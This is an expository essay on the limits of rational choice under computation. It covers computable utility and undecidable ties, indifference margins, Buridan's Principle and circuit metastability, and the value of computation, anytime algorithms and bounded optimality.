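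Lopez-Wild's agent has complete and transitive preferences and meets the other von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Its preferences must also be continuous, so that a small enough change to a gamble never overturns a strict preference. Finally, for each simple gamble (one with finitely many outcomes and fractions as probabilities), one program must list every gamble the agent strictly prefers to it, and another must list every gamble the agent likes strictly less. There may be too many gambles to list one by one, so the programs list small regions that together cover them.

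To compute utilities, Lopez-Wild picks two simple gambles, assigns a utility of 0 to the worse one and 1 to the better one, and mixes them. A mixture with a probability q of the better gamble has a utility of q. A program can then place another gamble between the two by waiting for the lists to show that it is better than some mixtures and worse than others. The bounds on its utility keep narrowing, and the program never has to identify the mixture that is exactly as good.

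For any simple gamble, a program can list the other simple gambles that are not tied with it, because every strict preference eventually appears on a list of strict preferences. Ties never appear on these lists, so the program can rule out ties but can't in general confirm them. This follows directly from Lopez-Wild's definition, which requires only such lists. The lists are also enough, by the theorem, to compute a utility function. So an agent with unlimited time and memory can satisfy every von Neumann-Morgenstern condition and still have no general method for reporting indifference.

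Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If a program can compute the utility function and the set of outcomes is computably compact, the agent's preferences meet the conditions above. Computable compactness means roughly that a program can detect when finitely many regions cover the whole set, as it can for the numbers from 0 to 10. Whether the converse holds without computable compactness is an open question.

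MacIver starts instead from the original theorem, which assumes an agent that can compare any two lotteries, including tied ones. We can approximate the utility of any lottery by using the agent's answers to repeatedly halve a range of probabilities. But no procedure that is sure to finish can reconstruct all the agent's answers from these approximations alone, because it can't detect the ties.

Economists studied related questions earlier. Kramer showed in 1974 that a machine with finite memory can't choose rationally from an infinite set of options. Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, extended this result to general computers and to a continuum of options, which the computer represents by rational approximations. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, obtained more positive results for consumers whose preferences a program can compute.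 Such consumers have a computable utility function and, under further conditions, computable demand.

### When a program can confirm a tie

Fractions are easy to compare. A program can compare 3/4 with 5/7 by multiplying 3 by 7 and 5 by 4. Since 21 is greater than 20, 3/4 is larger. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) contrasts fractions with computable real numbers in this respect. If every probability and utility is a fraction and each option has finitely many outcomes, the expected utilities are also fractions, so a program can test whether they are equal. MacIver concedes that this assumption removes his problem, but he thinks real numbers are a better model of physical measurement.

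The agent needs the fraction itself, not just a program that approximates it. In the halting example, A and B are both fractions whether or not P halts, but the comparison is hard because the agent doesn't know which fraction A is.

Symbolic calculation lets a program compare more numbers exactly. The decimals of √2 × √3 and √6 agree however many of them a program computes, but a line of algebra proves that the two numbers are equal. Borel suggested another approach, using what we know about how two numbers arise to work out the smallest amount by which they could differ if they are unequal.

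Suppose, for example, that all probabilities are whole percentages and all utilities are whole numbers. Every expected utility is then a multiple of 0.01, so unequal ones differ by at least 0.01. By round 8, the ranges are less than 0.004 wide. If they still overlap, the values differ by less than 0.008. Overlap alone would not prove a tie, but this difference is below the 0.01 minimum, so the values must be equal.

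An agent can use symmetry to prove that two options are equal without calculating their values. Suppose one bet pays a prize if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays the same prize if it lands tails. If the agent cares only about the prize, the bets are equally good, because swapping heads and tails turns one into the other. The agent can prove this even if it can only approximate the utility of the prize.

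However, no reliable proof method can establish every tie. If one could, the agent could search for a proof of equality while also running the refinement procedure. The search would finish if the options were tied, and the refinement would finish if they were not, so the agent could always determine whether two values are equal, which is impossible. The same limit applies to an agent that chooses by searching for proofs, if its utilities are computable real numbers.

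### Equal within a margin

An agent can guarantee an answer if it accepts "within a margin m" in place of exact equality. It narrows the ranges for A and B until either they separate or the largest possible difference between A and B is below m. In the first case it reports which option is better, and in the second that they are within the margin. It always finishes, because once both ranges are narrower than m/2, they either are separate or contain only values less than m apart. For a margin of 0.01, it finishes by round 8.

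The two reports can both be correct for the same pair. If A is better by half the margin, the agent may first detect the difference or first find that it is below m, and which report it gives can depend on the approximations it uses. Requiring it to say "within the margin" exactly when the difference is at most m would recreate the original problem, since the agent would have to recognise a difference of exactly m.

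This procedure must not record "within the margin" as "equal", because being within a margin is not transitive. If options X, Y and Z have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 times the margin, then X is within the margin of Y and Y is within the margin of Z, but Z is better than X by more than the margin.

In 1956, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce illustrated this with coffee. Someone who prefers one cube of sugar to five is given 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so has no preference between them, but prefers the first cup to the last. Luce called this pattern a semiorder. In the simplest case, the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's utility exceeds the second's by more than a fixed threshold. Lack of preference is not transitive, but strict preference still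 is, because two differences above the threshold add up to a larger one.

Statisticians use a margin in ranking and selection, where the task is to find the best of several options from noisy samples. Robert Bechhofer introduced the indifference zone in 1954. The user chooses δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and a required probability of success, such as 95%. The method then takes enough samples to pick the best option with at least that probability whenever that option leads the others by δ or more.

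For two options with a known standard deviation of 1, the user can draw 2 × (1.645/δ)² samples of each and pick the one with the higher average. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to a 95% success rate. With δ = 0.01, this takes about 54,000 samples of each option, even if the options are tied. If the true gap is smaller than δ, the 95% success rate may not hold, but either choice is less than δ from the best. "Indifference" here means that the user has decided to ignore small differences, not that the samples have shown the options to be equally good.

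### Is a margin all the agent needs?

For a single choice, an agent usually doesn't need to know whether two options are exactly equal. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues this for agents that maximise expected future reward. It says that trying to find out whether two actions have exactly the same value "seems like a waste of resources". The agent can instead approximate each action's value to within ε/2, for some small ε, and take the action with the highest approximation. That action is less than ε worse than the best one.

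If such an agent knows its environment and can compute how that environment behaves, a program can find an action within ε of the best. For an exactly best action, Leike and Hutter show only that a program can make provisional choices that eventually settle on one, without being able to tell when they have settled. Accepting an action within ε of the best removes this uncertainty, and the agent can make the resulting loss as small as it likes by choosing a smaller ε.

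The margin works less well when something else depends on whether two options are equal. Suppose a hospital ranks treatments by expected benefit and uses cost only to break ties. Let X, Y and Z from the example above be treatments, with X the cheapest and Z the most expensive. If the hospital treats differences within the margin as ties, it chooses X over Y and Y over Z on cost, but Z over X because Z's benefit is greater by more than the margin. Its preferences form a cycle, even though the treatments have a consistent order by benefit and another by cost.

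An option whose value is within a small margin of the best may still be very different from the best option. Two portfolios, for example, may have almost the same expected utility but contain entirely different investments. The method of Leike and Hutter is therefore compatible with the result of Lee and colleagues, who measure the distance between solutions rather than the difference in their value.

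A margin doesn't help either if the agent can't approximate the values with a known error. Leike and Hutter show this for a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers an enormous class of possible environments. In their example, one action brings a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other brings a reward of 1 at every later step if a certain search succeeds, and otherwise the environment eventually ends. When the agent takes all the environments it considers into account, the better action is worth at least 1/8 more than the other. Yet no program can always pick an action within 1/9 of the best, because its choices would reveal whether each search succeeds, which no program can determine in general.

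The agent choosing between A and B can approximate their values, but at its deadline either option could still be better by as much as 1.1. To show that the options are equal to within a margin of 0.01, the agent would need much narrower ranges for their values. It could finish on time by raising the margin above 1.1, but it would then be ignoring large differences only because it had no time to examine them.

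## Can a time limit guarantee that a decision is made?

A time limit can guarantee that a program stops and reports something, if the program counts its own steps and nothing changes its inputs while it reads them. It can't guarantee that a physical device, an animal or a person will settle on one of several distinct options by a given moment. The agent comparing A and B might adopt the rule "if there is no verdict at the deadline, take the default action", but to follow this rule it must decide whether it has reached a verdict.

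### Buridan's ass

A hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to choose one over the other, so it stays there and starves. The puzzle is called Buridan's ass, after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher who thought that a person facing two equally good courses could only suspend judgement until circumstances changed. Buridan never wrote about the ass, which later writers invented to mock his view. Before Buridan, the Persian scholar al-Ghazali discussed a man who wants two equally good dates and can take only one. He held that the man would take one.

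Al-Ghazali's answer works for an agent that knows the options are tied and can pick one at random. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan’s Principle*, which a journal published only in 2012, raised a different problem by treating the ass as a physical mechanism. His argument doesn't depend on what the ass thinks about the hay:

1. Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. The ass starts at position x, and Aₜ(x) is its position after t seconds.
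2. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1.
3. Physical mechanisms are continuous, so a small enough change in x makes only a small change in Aₜ(x).
4. As x goes from 0 to 1, Aₜ(x) therefore goes from 0 to 1 without jumping. For some range of starting positions, the ass is still between the bales at time t.

The argument works for any t, including times by which the ass has starved. Lamport concludes more generally that no mechanism can make a discrete decision about a continuously varying input within a bounded time, and he calls this Buridan's Principle. A decision is discrete if its possible results are separate, with nothing in between, and the time is bounded if a single limit covers every input.

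Suppose the bales are 20 metres apart and the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every second. If it starts 1 centimetre from the midpoint, it reaches a bale in about 10 seconds. If it starts 1 millimetre away, it takes about 13 seconds. To be still on its way after a minute, it must start within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres of the midpoint, far less than the width of a proton. Lamport likewise explains that we don't find asses starved between bales because they would starve only from a tiny range of starting positions.

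Lamport gives an example in which a few seconds of indecision can be fatal. A driver stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either cross ahead of the train or wait for it. If he arrives early enough, the car is on the far side when the train comes, and if he arrives late enough, it is on the near side. By continuity, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track. A driver who arrives at one of these times might start to cross, hesitate and switch between the brake and the accelerator, although either crossing promptly or waiting would have been safe.

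### A default at the deadline

People who hear the argument usually suggest that the driver should stop whenever he can't decide whether it is safe to cross. Lamport replies that the driver must then decide whether he can decide. The driver's state of mind may vary continuously from "clearly safe" through hesitation to "clearly undecided", and the rule needs a sharp cutoff somewhere in that range. Near the cutoff, he may fail to work out in time whether the rule applies.

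In *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, Branicky (1993) proved that no device can always report within a fixed time which of two buttons someone pressed first, if it behaves the same way every time and its parts respond continuously. This holds even if either answer is acceptable when the presses are close together. As the interval between the presses varies, the output would have to jump from one permitted answer to another, which a continuous device can't do. The proof still works if we allow a third output that means "I don't know" or "flip a coin", because this only adds more boundaries at which the device can get stuck.

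In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a similar proposal, made by a writer in the *New York Times* in 2008, to settle very close elections by tossing a coin and so avoid lawsuits over the exact count. The principle doesn't strictly apply, because vote counts are whole numbers, but the proposal has a similar flaw. The candidates could sue over whether the count was close enough for a coin toss.

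An agent can avoid the problem by fixing its action in advance, for example by always waiting for the train. It then has no decision to make. Lamport thinks this is rarely practical, since nobody will wait at a crossing for a train that is an hour away.

### Noise and quantum measurement

Noise does not guarantee that an undecided mechanism will reach a decision. Tiny vibrations stop anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, and Lamport agrees that noise can likewise make it impossible to starve Buridan's ass deliberately. But he says noise doesn't rule out accidental starvation. If the ball lands at random, vibrations are as likely to keep it on the edge as to knock it off. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017), written in 1976, treats noise as one more unpredictable input. Some combinations of input and noise still leave the device undecided, though nobody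 can predict which.

Lamport also considers whether quantum mechanics could avoid the problem, since some measurements have only discrete results. The spin of an electron, for example, always turns out to be "up" or "down". In his device, a changing signal controls a magnet, the magnet sets an electron's spin, and two detectors register the result. For the device to finish by a fixed time, the electron must start within a limited region. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, it then has some chance of moving very fast. A fast enough electron passes between the detectors before the device has deflected it far enough to hit either.

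This rules out one device, but Lamport admits he has no general argument for quantum systems. He also points out that no experiment could prove that a decision time is unbounded, because a device that hasn't decided after a week might still always decide within a year. In practice, then, a decision may occasionally take much longer than usual.

### When waiting is safe

A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road must pass it on the left or the right. If he keeps going at the same speed, some starting positions lead him into the tree. He can avoid hitting it by slowing down more the closer his path comes to the tree, and stopping before he reaches it, but he may then take a long time to choose a side.

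Slowing down succeeds where the default rule failed because the driver's speed can vary continuously with his position, so he doesn't need a sharp test of whether he is undecided, and because stopping is safe. The driver at the railway crossing can't safely stop at every position, because the positions between "waiting" and "across" include the track. Lamport shows that aircraft on a collision course are also at risk if they can't stop. Some starting positions lead to a crash even though the aircraft can pass each other in any direction and so don't face a discrete choice.

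A limited agent is therefore safest if it is already carrying out an acceptable default while it thinks, and leaves it only after reaching a verdict. Even then, it may start to leave too late to finish by a deadline. (Which default is acceptable is a separate question.)

### The arbiter problem in computers

An arbiter is a device that makes a discrete choice from a continuous input. Computers need arbiters to deal with signals from outside. A device such as a keyboard signals the computer by setting an interrupt flag, which the computer checks at every instruction. A computer that uses 0 volts for "no" and 5 volts for "yes" may check the flag while the flag's voltage is passing through 2.5. It makes little difference whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, but some of its circuits may read 2.5 volts as "no" and others as "yes".

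In *Metastability and Synchronizers*, Ginosar (2011) describes a spacecraft under test whose designers had fed one outside signal into two separate circuits. The circuits produced different results, too many units switched on at once, and the power supply blew up.

According to Lamport's note on *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, designers understood the arbiter problem in the 1950s, forgot it, and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. Many resisted the continuity argument because a flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit, has only two stable states. Lamport and Palais reply that a flip-flop can take arbitrarily long to reach one of them. Until it settles, it is metastable, like a ball balanced at the top of a hill.

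According to Ginosar, the circuit stays there for a time of τ·ln(V₁/V₀), where V₀ is the initial difference between two voltages inside it, V₁ is the difference at which it settles, and τ is a constant of the circuit. The time is logarithmic because the difference grows exponentially. Branicky finds the same pattern for his two buttons. If the presses are ε seconds apart, the best possible device needs a time that grows in proportion to ln(1/ε), so each halving of the interval adds a fixed delay.

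Engineers can't eliminate these delays, but they can make it very unlikely that one outlasts the time allowed. They add a synchroniser, a circuit that holds the incoming signal for a while before anything else uses it. Ginosar derives the mean time between failures (MTBF) as

MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (T_W × F_C × F_D)

Here S is the waiting time, F_C is the clock frequency, and F_D is the number of input changes per second. T_W is the short window around each clock tick in which a change can make the circuit metastable. The denominator is the number of times per second that the circuit becomes metastable, and e^(−S/τ) is the probability that a metastable circuit still hasn't settled after time S.

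Suppose τ and T_W are both 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the clock runs at 1 GHz, and the input changes 100 million times a second. The circuit then becomes metastable 5 million times a second:

| Waiting time | Chance that a metastable circuit is still undecided | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nanoseconds | 5 in 100,000 | 0.004 seconds |
| 1 nanosecond | 2 in a billion | 97 seconds |
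| 1.5 nanoseconds | 9 in 100 trillion | 25 days |
| 2 nanoseconds | 4 in a billion billion | About 1,500 years |

Waiting an extra nanosecond makes failures about 485 million times rarer. The failure rate is equally sensitive to τ, which Ginosar says can rise by orders of magnitude at low voltages or extreme temperatures. If τ doubled to 100 picoseconds, a wait of 2 nanoseconds would again give a failure every 97 seconds.

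A computer could instead wait until the arbiter has decided before starting the next instruction. The average delay would be short, but most computers start each instruction on a clock tick. Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen (2016), in *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, propose a way to continue without waiting. They encode numbers so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit. If a measurement falls between 6 and 7, only that bit is undecided, and the result is 6 or 7 however the bit settles. Their circuits then keep the uncertainty from spreading, using Kleene's three-valued logic.

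This approach can take a lot of computation for general programs. Bund, Leshem and Medina (2026), in *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines*, show that no program can always work out how many different outputs another program could give once its uncertain input bits settle. Even for programs that run quickly, no known method of checking every way that many uncertain bits could settle is fast in all cases.

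### Programs that count their steps

Even if every discrete decision on a continuous input can take too long, digital computers can work because, as Lamport explains, most of their decisions don't have continuous inputs. Each stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer reads the bit only after the voltage has settled. A continuous mechanism can give different answers for separate groups of inputs because no path of intermediate inputs connects the groups.

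The agent comparing A and B can therefore stop on time if it is an ordinary clocked program with its probabilities and utilities already in memory. It adds 1 to a counter at every step and returns "undetermined" if it has no verdict when the counter reaches T. Bund and colleagues give the textbook definition of such a machine, which simulates another program for T steps, passes on the answer if there is one, and otherwise outputs a special failure symbol. That symbol is as definite as "yes" or "no", unlike a metastable voltage, which other circuits may read either way.

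The guarantee holds only when the limit is a number of steps. If the deadline is a signal from outside, such as a person pressing a stop button, the computer again needs an arbiter to decide whether the signal arrived before the next step.

The clocked program is safe because its inputs stay fixed while it reads them; discrete values alone don't explain its safety. *A new explanation of the glitch phenomenon* (Anderson and Gouda, 1991) models circuits without a common clock in purely discrete terms and shows that, under very mild restrictions, a perfectly reliable arbiter still can't exist. This result contradicts the long-standing view that continuity is what makes such an arbiter impossible. Neither the discrete argument nor the one from continuity applies to the clocked program, since both depend on inputs that can change while they are being read.

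However, results in discrete models may not hold for real circuits. In *Unfaithful Glitch Propagation in Existing Binary Circuit Models*, Függer, Nowak and Schmid (2013) found that several standard models allow a bounded-time solution to a closely related problem that real circuits can't solve in bounded time.

A step limit also doesn't let the agent predict which comparisons will time out. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) considers a general method for predicting whether any given program will decide within its time limit, and what it will decide. If such a method always finished within the same limit, we could write a program that applies the method to itself, then answers "no" if the prediction is "yes" and "yes" otherwise. This program would also finish in time, so the prediction about it would be wrong. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the limit. Shortcuts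 may exist for particular comparisons, but in general the agent may have to run a comparison to find out whether it finishes in time.

### People who cannot decide in time

In 2022 the philosopher Daniel Coren argued that Lamport's principle applies to people in everything from walking to answering interview questions, because they must choose between distinct actions in a limited time and what they see and hear varies continuously. He concluded that nobody can be certain of deciding within a time limit, however long it is.

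He proposes that responsibility for omissions differs from responsibility for actions, since someone who fails to act because they could not decide in time may not be to blame. He also applies the principle to akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, and to the role of degrees of belief in decision theory. For that theory, the principle implies that no person can be certain of following a rule such as "by noon, take the best option, or the default if you haven't found it".

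Coren's argument works only if a person's behaviour depends continuously on what they perceive, and he regards the other differences between brains and circuits as irrelevant. Lamport and Palais are more cautious about continuity. They could derive it for devices described by ordinary differential equations, but they knew of no general result for partial differential equations, which describe systems whose state varies across space as well as time. A detailed model of the brain might well need partial differential equations.

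The proof also does not show how often such failures occur. Coren accepts that it is compatible with one failure in a thousand decisions or one in a trillion. If they are extremely rare, a driver who misses a deadline probably missed it for another reason, and the principle is little excuse. Lamport suspects that indecision causes some serious road accidents, but he knows of no investigation that has considered the possibility.

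## When is it rational to stop computing?

A program that stops because of a time limit has not necessarily stopped at a good moment. In 1967 Savage illustrated the problem of when to stop with a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory assumes logical omniscience, so people could follow it fully only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

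On most accounts since then, an agent should go on computing as long as it expects the improvement in its choice to be worth more than the resources the computation uses. But estimating the improvement also takes computation. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argued that a theory can allow for this without contradiction, but did not give agents a method for doing it.

### The value of computation

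The British mathematician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality follows the standard theory and ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Russell and Subramanian quote his 1971 definition of Type II rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995): "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A Type II agent can rationally take the worse of two options if the time and effort needed to find the better one would have outweighed the difference between them.

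The computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied this idea to programs that advise doctors. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), separates the value of the best available action from the costs of reasoning about it, such as delay. The net value of computation is the increase in the first minus the increase in the second. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do, in 1991. They treat each possible computation as an action with an expected value of its own. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula for this value, which in words is:

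VOC = E[value of the best option after computing] − value of the best option now − cost

The value of computation (VOC) is how much a computation is expected to improve an agent's choice, minus the utility lost by computing. The agent measures this improvement with its estimates of each option's expected utility, averaging over the results that the computation might give. It performs the computation with the highest VOC, and stops when no computation has a positive one.

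To use the formula, an agent must assign probabilities to the results of its own arithmetic. A logically omniscient agent can't do this, because it is already certain of every result. Lipman avoids this problem by letting the agent consider logically impossible states of the world. Someone who hasn't checked whether a long number is prime may give some probability to each answer, and computing removes the impossible one. Lipman traces this approach to the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage.

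### Three ways to reach the same choice

Suppose an agent with two options knows that A is worth 5.0 and estimates B at 4.8. If it had to choose now, it would take A. One more computation would show that B is worth either 2.8 or 6.8, which the agent considers equally likely. It will take A and get 5.0 if the result is 2.8, or switch to B and get 6.8 if the result is 6.8. The average is 5.9, so the computation is worth 5.9 − 5.0 = 0.9 before subtracting the value of the time and other resources it uses.

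If we subtract 0.3 for the effort of computing, the computation's net value is 0.6 and the agent should do it. If we subtract 2, the net value is −1.1 and the agent should take A immediately, even though there is an even chance that B is better by 1.8.

Suppose instead that the agent knows B is within 0.1 of 4.8. Even at 4.9, B would be worse than A, so finding its exact value can't change the choice. The computation therefore has no value, and the agent should stop however little computing it would take. Very little is at stake, since A and B differ by at most 0.3.

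| What the agent knows about B | Value of computing before costs | Cost | What the agent does | Comparison at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 or 6.8, equally likely | 0.9 | 0.3 | Computes, and takes A if the result is 2.8 | Finished: A is better |
| 2.8 or 6.8, equally likely | 0.9 | 2 | Takes A without computing | Undetermined |
| Between 4.7 and 4.9 | 0 | Any | Takes A without computing | Finished: A is better |

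All three cases can end with the agent taking A. An agent that knew both options were worth exactly 5.0 would also have no reason to compute, and might also take A. Stopping therefore doesn't show whether an agent has found the better option, found a tie or given up because the answer was too expensive. (How long it spent before stopping may be better evidence.)

In the third case the agent could still learn something by computing, since it doesn't know B's exact value. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) discusses this difference between information and usefulness more generally. If the agent's only task is to state probabilities that are scored by a logarithmic rule, the information it expects to gain from one more computation equals the improvement it expects in its score. For other kinds of decision, the two can differ.

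The same formula shows whether the deadline in the original three-option example stopped the agent at a sensible point. Option A had a range of 4.2 to 6.1, and option B had a range of 5.0 to 5.3. If the agent considers all values within each range equally likely, finishing the calculation for A would improve its choice by about 0.24 on average, before subtracting any loss from the extra computation. Finishing B instead would improve it by only about 0.04, because B's range is so narrow. Once the agent had finished A, finishing B as well would add only about 0.002 on average. The deadline therefore came too early if the loss from computing the rest of A's list would have been less than 0.24, but the agent could usually have left B's list unfinished.

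### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The formula above gives the value of a computation as if the agent had to choose immediately afterwards. This can go wrong when several computations together would change the choice but none would do so alone.

Suppose A is worth 5.0, the agent estimates B at 4.0, and two parts of B's calculation remain. Each part is equally likely to raise or lower B by 0.9, and computing it reduces the agent's total value by 0.05. After one part, the estimate for B will be 4.9 or 3.1. Both are below 5.0, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will take A without computing anything. But if both parts raise B, which has a probability of 1/4, B is worth 5.8 and the agent gains 0.8 by switching. The best plan is to compute the first part and go on to the second only if the first raises B. On average, this plan gains 0.2 from switching and loses 0.075 to computation,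 for a net gain of 0.125.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this mistake by defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the penalty for the whole sequence of computations. By this definition, the first computation in the example is worth 0.125.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption behind looking only one step ahead is "untenable in general". They still used it in a program for the board game Othello, which soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. But the assumption can fail badly when a program judges moves by random sampling. In *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), Tolpin and Shimony found that one more sample often has an estimated value of exactly zero, because no single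 result could change which move looks best.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that a rule that looks only one computation ahead may stop too early, but never continues too long, compared with the best possible policy. They propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. In simulated choices among 25 options, it did much better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

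They also show that the value of examining an option depends on the alternatives. In one of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. Finding the exact value of option 1 or option 2 reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should examine option 1 first. It would choose option 2 without examining anything, and it would not switch to option 3 even if option 2 turned out to be worth 0.25. If option 3 is worth 1, the agent should examine option 2 first, because it can switch to option 3 if option 2 turns out to be worth 0.25. No method that scores each option separately can give the right order in both cases.

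Suppose each computation lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount. The best policy then stops eventually, and its average number of computations is at most the expected gain from knowing everything, before subtracting any loss from computing, divided by the loss per computation. If the gain is 0.9 and the loss per computation is 0.01, the agent computes at most 90 times on average. In some problems, though, the best policy has no fixed limit on the number of computations. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent simulates the second option and counts successes minus failures. If the loss per simulation is small enough, it should continue while the count is −1, 0 or 1. Starting from 0, the count returns to 0 after two simulations with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. (Hay and colleagues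 give 1/3, which seems to be a slip.) This can happen any number of times in a row, though the probability of ten in a row is only about 3 in 10,000.

An unlucky agent may therefore use more resources on computing than the decision was ever worth, and still be right to continue at every step. It can't recover the resources it has already used, so only the benefit of further computing and the resources it would use matter.

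### Anytime algorithms

An agent that may have to stop computing at any moment needs an answer it can act on. In 1988 the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that always has a current best answer and tends to improve it with more time. The procedure that narrows the ranges for A and B becomes an anytime algorithm if it also tracks which option has the higher midpoint. Such an algorithm can name an option before it has finished the comparison, so it must report separately whether it has finished.

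Horvitz had described similar methods in 1987 under the name "flexible" inference. He wanted the value of the answer to rise smoothly with computing time until it matched the value of the complete solution. He noted that such methods usually take longer to reach the complete solution, because producing useful partial results adds work.

With an anytime algorithm, the agent can look for the best time to stop. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 10, and each minute of computing halves the difference between the current answer's value and 10:

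| Minutes of computing | Value of the answer | After a cost of 1 per minute | After a cost of 3 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 5.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 5.38 | −2.63 |

If each minute of delay lowers the agent's utility by 1, it should stop after three minutes, even though the answer is still improving. If each minute lowers it by 3, the agent should stop after one.

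In Horvitz's example, a program is estimating the probability that an intensive care patient with breathing problems has a condition whose treatment is dangerous or expensive. A longer calculation gives a more precise probability, but the patient is gasping for breath. The program can use a method that is better in the long run or one that gives useful results sooner. If the patient's oxygen falls to a critical level, the faster method becomes the better choice. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored default rule that needs almost no computation may be better than either.

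Uncertainty about the deadline also affects which procedure the agent should run. Russell and Subramanian consider three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is exactly 10 seconds away, the agent should run only the slowest, for a value of 0.7. But if the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected value is 0.21. Running all three in order, and keeping the best answer so far, gives 0.25. Running only the 5-second procedure, which has a 50% chance of finishing, also gives 0.25, so having an early answer to fall back on is not always an advantage.

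### Fredkin's paradox and the cost of deciding how long to decide

Near-ties take a lot of computation to settle, which is an example of Fredkin's paradox. The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less.

The value of computation only partly solves this problem. Before an agent can dismiss a decision as unimportant, it needs some limit on how much it could lose, and finding that limit takes computation too. If the agent knows that two options differ by at most 0.001, further computing can't improve its choice by more than 0.001, and it should stop unless computing takes almost no resources. But an agent that finds a choice difficult doesn't always know that the options are close. When B might be worth 2.8 or 6.8, the estimates for A and B differ by only 0.2, yet the true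 difference is about 2 in either case.

In the first of the three cases above, computing had a net value of 0.6. If the agent loses 0.7 by working out that figure, it would have done better to take A at once. It could first ask whether the figure is worth working out, but answering that question also uses resources, which leads to a regress. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) examines how much of its resources an agent should devote to planning a computation, since those resources are then unavailable for solving the problem. Horvitz had accepted in 1987 that designers would often have to limit such planning by experiment or rule of thumb.

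According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), Russell and Wefald recognised that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but that doing some metareasoning can still be better than doing none or solving the problem completely.

Lipman asks whether a theory can describe the whole regress without contradiction. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) could be 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. The agent knows how f is defined but not what f(1) is. It can try to compute f(1) before choosing, but it may not know which method is best. It can also buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language, and it may be unsure about those options as well.

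Lipman starts with the set of actions and repeatedly adds the procedures for choosing among everything already in the set. An ordinary infinite sequence of additions may never complete the set, but a transfinite sequence, which continues beyond it, eventually reaches a set that needs no additions. This set contains every option, including every way for the agent to resolve its uncertainty about the options. The agent then picks whatever seems best to it.

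Lipman's result answers Savage's question by showing that allowing for the resources that thinking uses needn't lead to a paradox. But it doesn't help an agent with a deadline, because only the theorist works through the sequence. Lipman assumes that the agent already has an impression, possibly a very bad one, of which option in the complete set is best.

### Judging the program instead of each decision

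Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what has to be optimal. They argue that Good's Type II rationality asks too much, because the agent must find the best sequence of computations for each decision, and this may be harder than the decision itself. They call their alternative bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program available for its machine and the situations it is likely to face:

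l* = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, E is a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of running the program on M in those environments. The utility already reflects any delay, since computing for too long makes the program act too late.

Some program always meets this standard on a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Only finitely many programs fit on a chess computer with 8 megabytes, so at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules. The standard theory demands the best move at every turn. A program could find such moves by searching the game to its end, but it would lose on time because the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, according to Russell and Subramanian.

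A designer can settle questions that would take an agent too many resources to consider. Suppose, for example, that an agent faces many decisions. In half of them, a computation improves the result by 0.9 units of utility, and in the other half it doesn't improve it at all. The computation always uses resources worth 0.3 units. A program that always computes gains 0.15 units per decision on average. A program that first checks whether computing would help, and computes only when it would, gains 0.30 units minus the value of the resources the check uses. If the check uses 0.1 units, the second program is better, but if it uses 0.2, the first is better, even though half its computations are useless.

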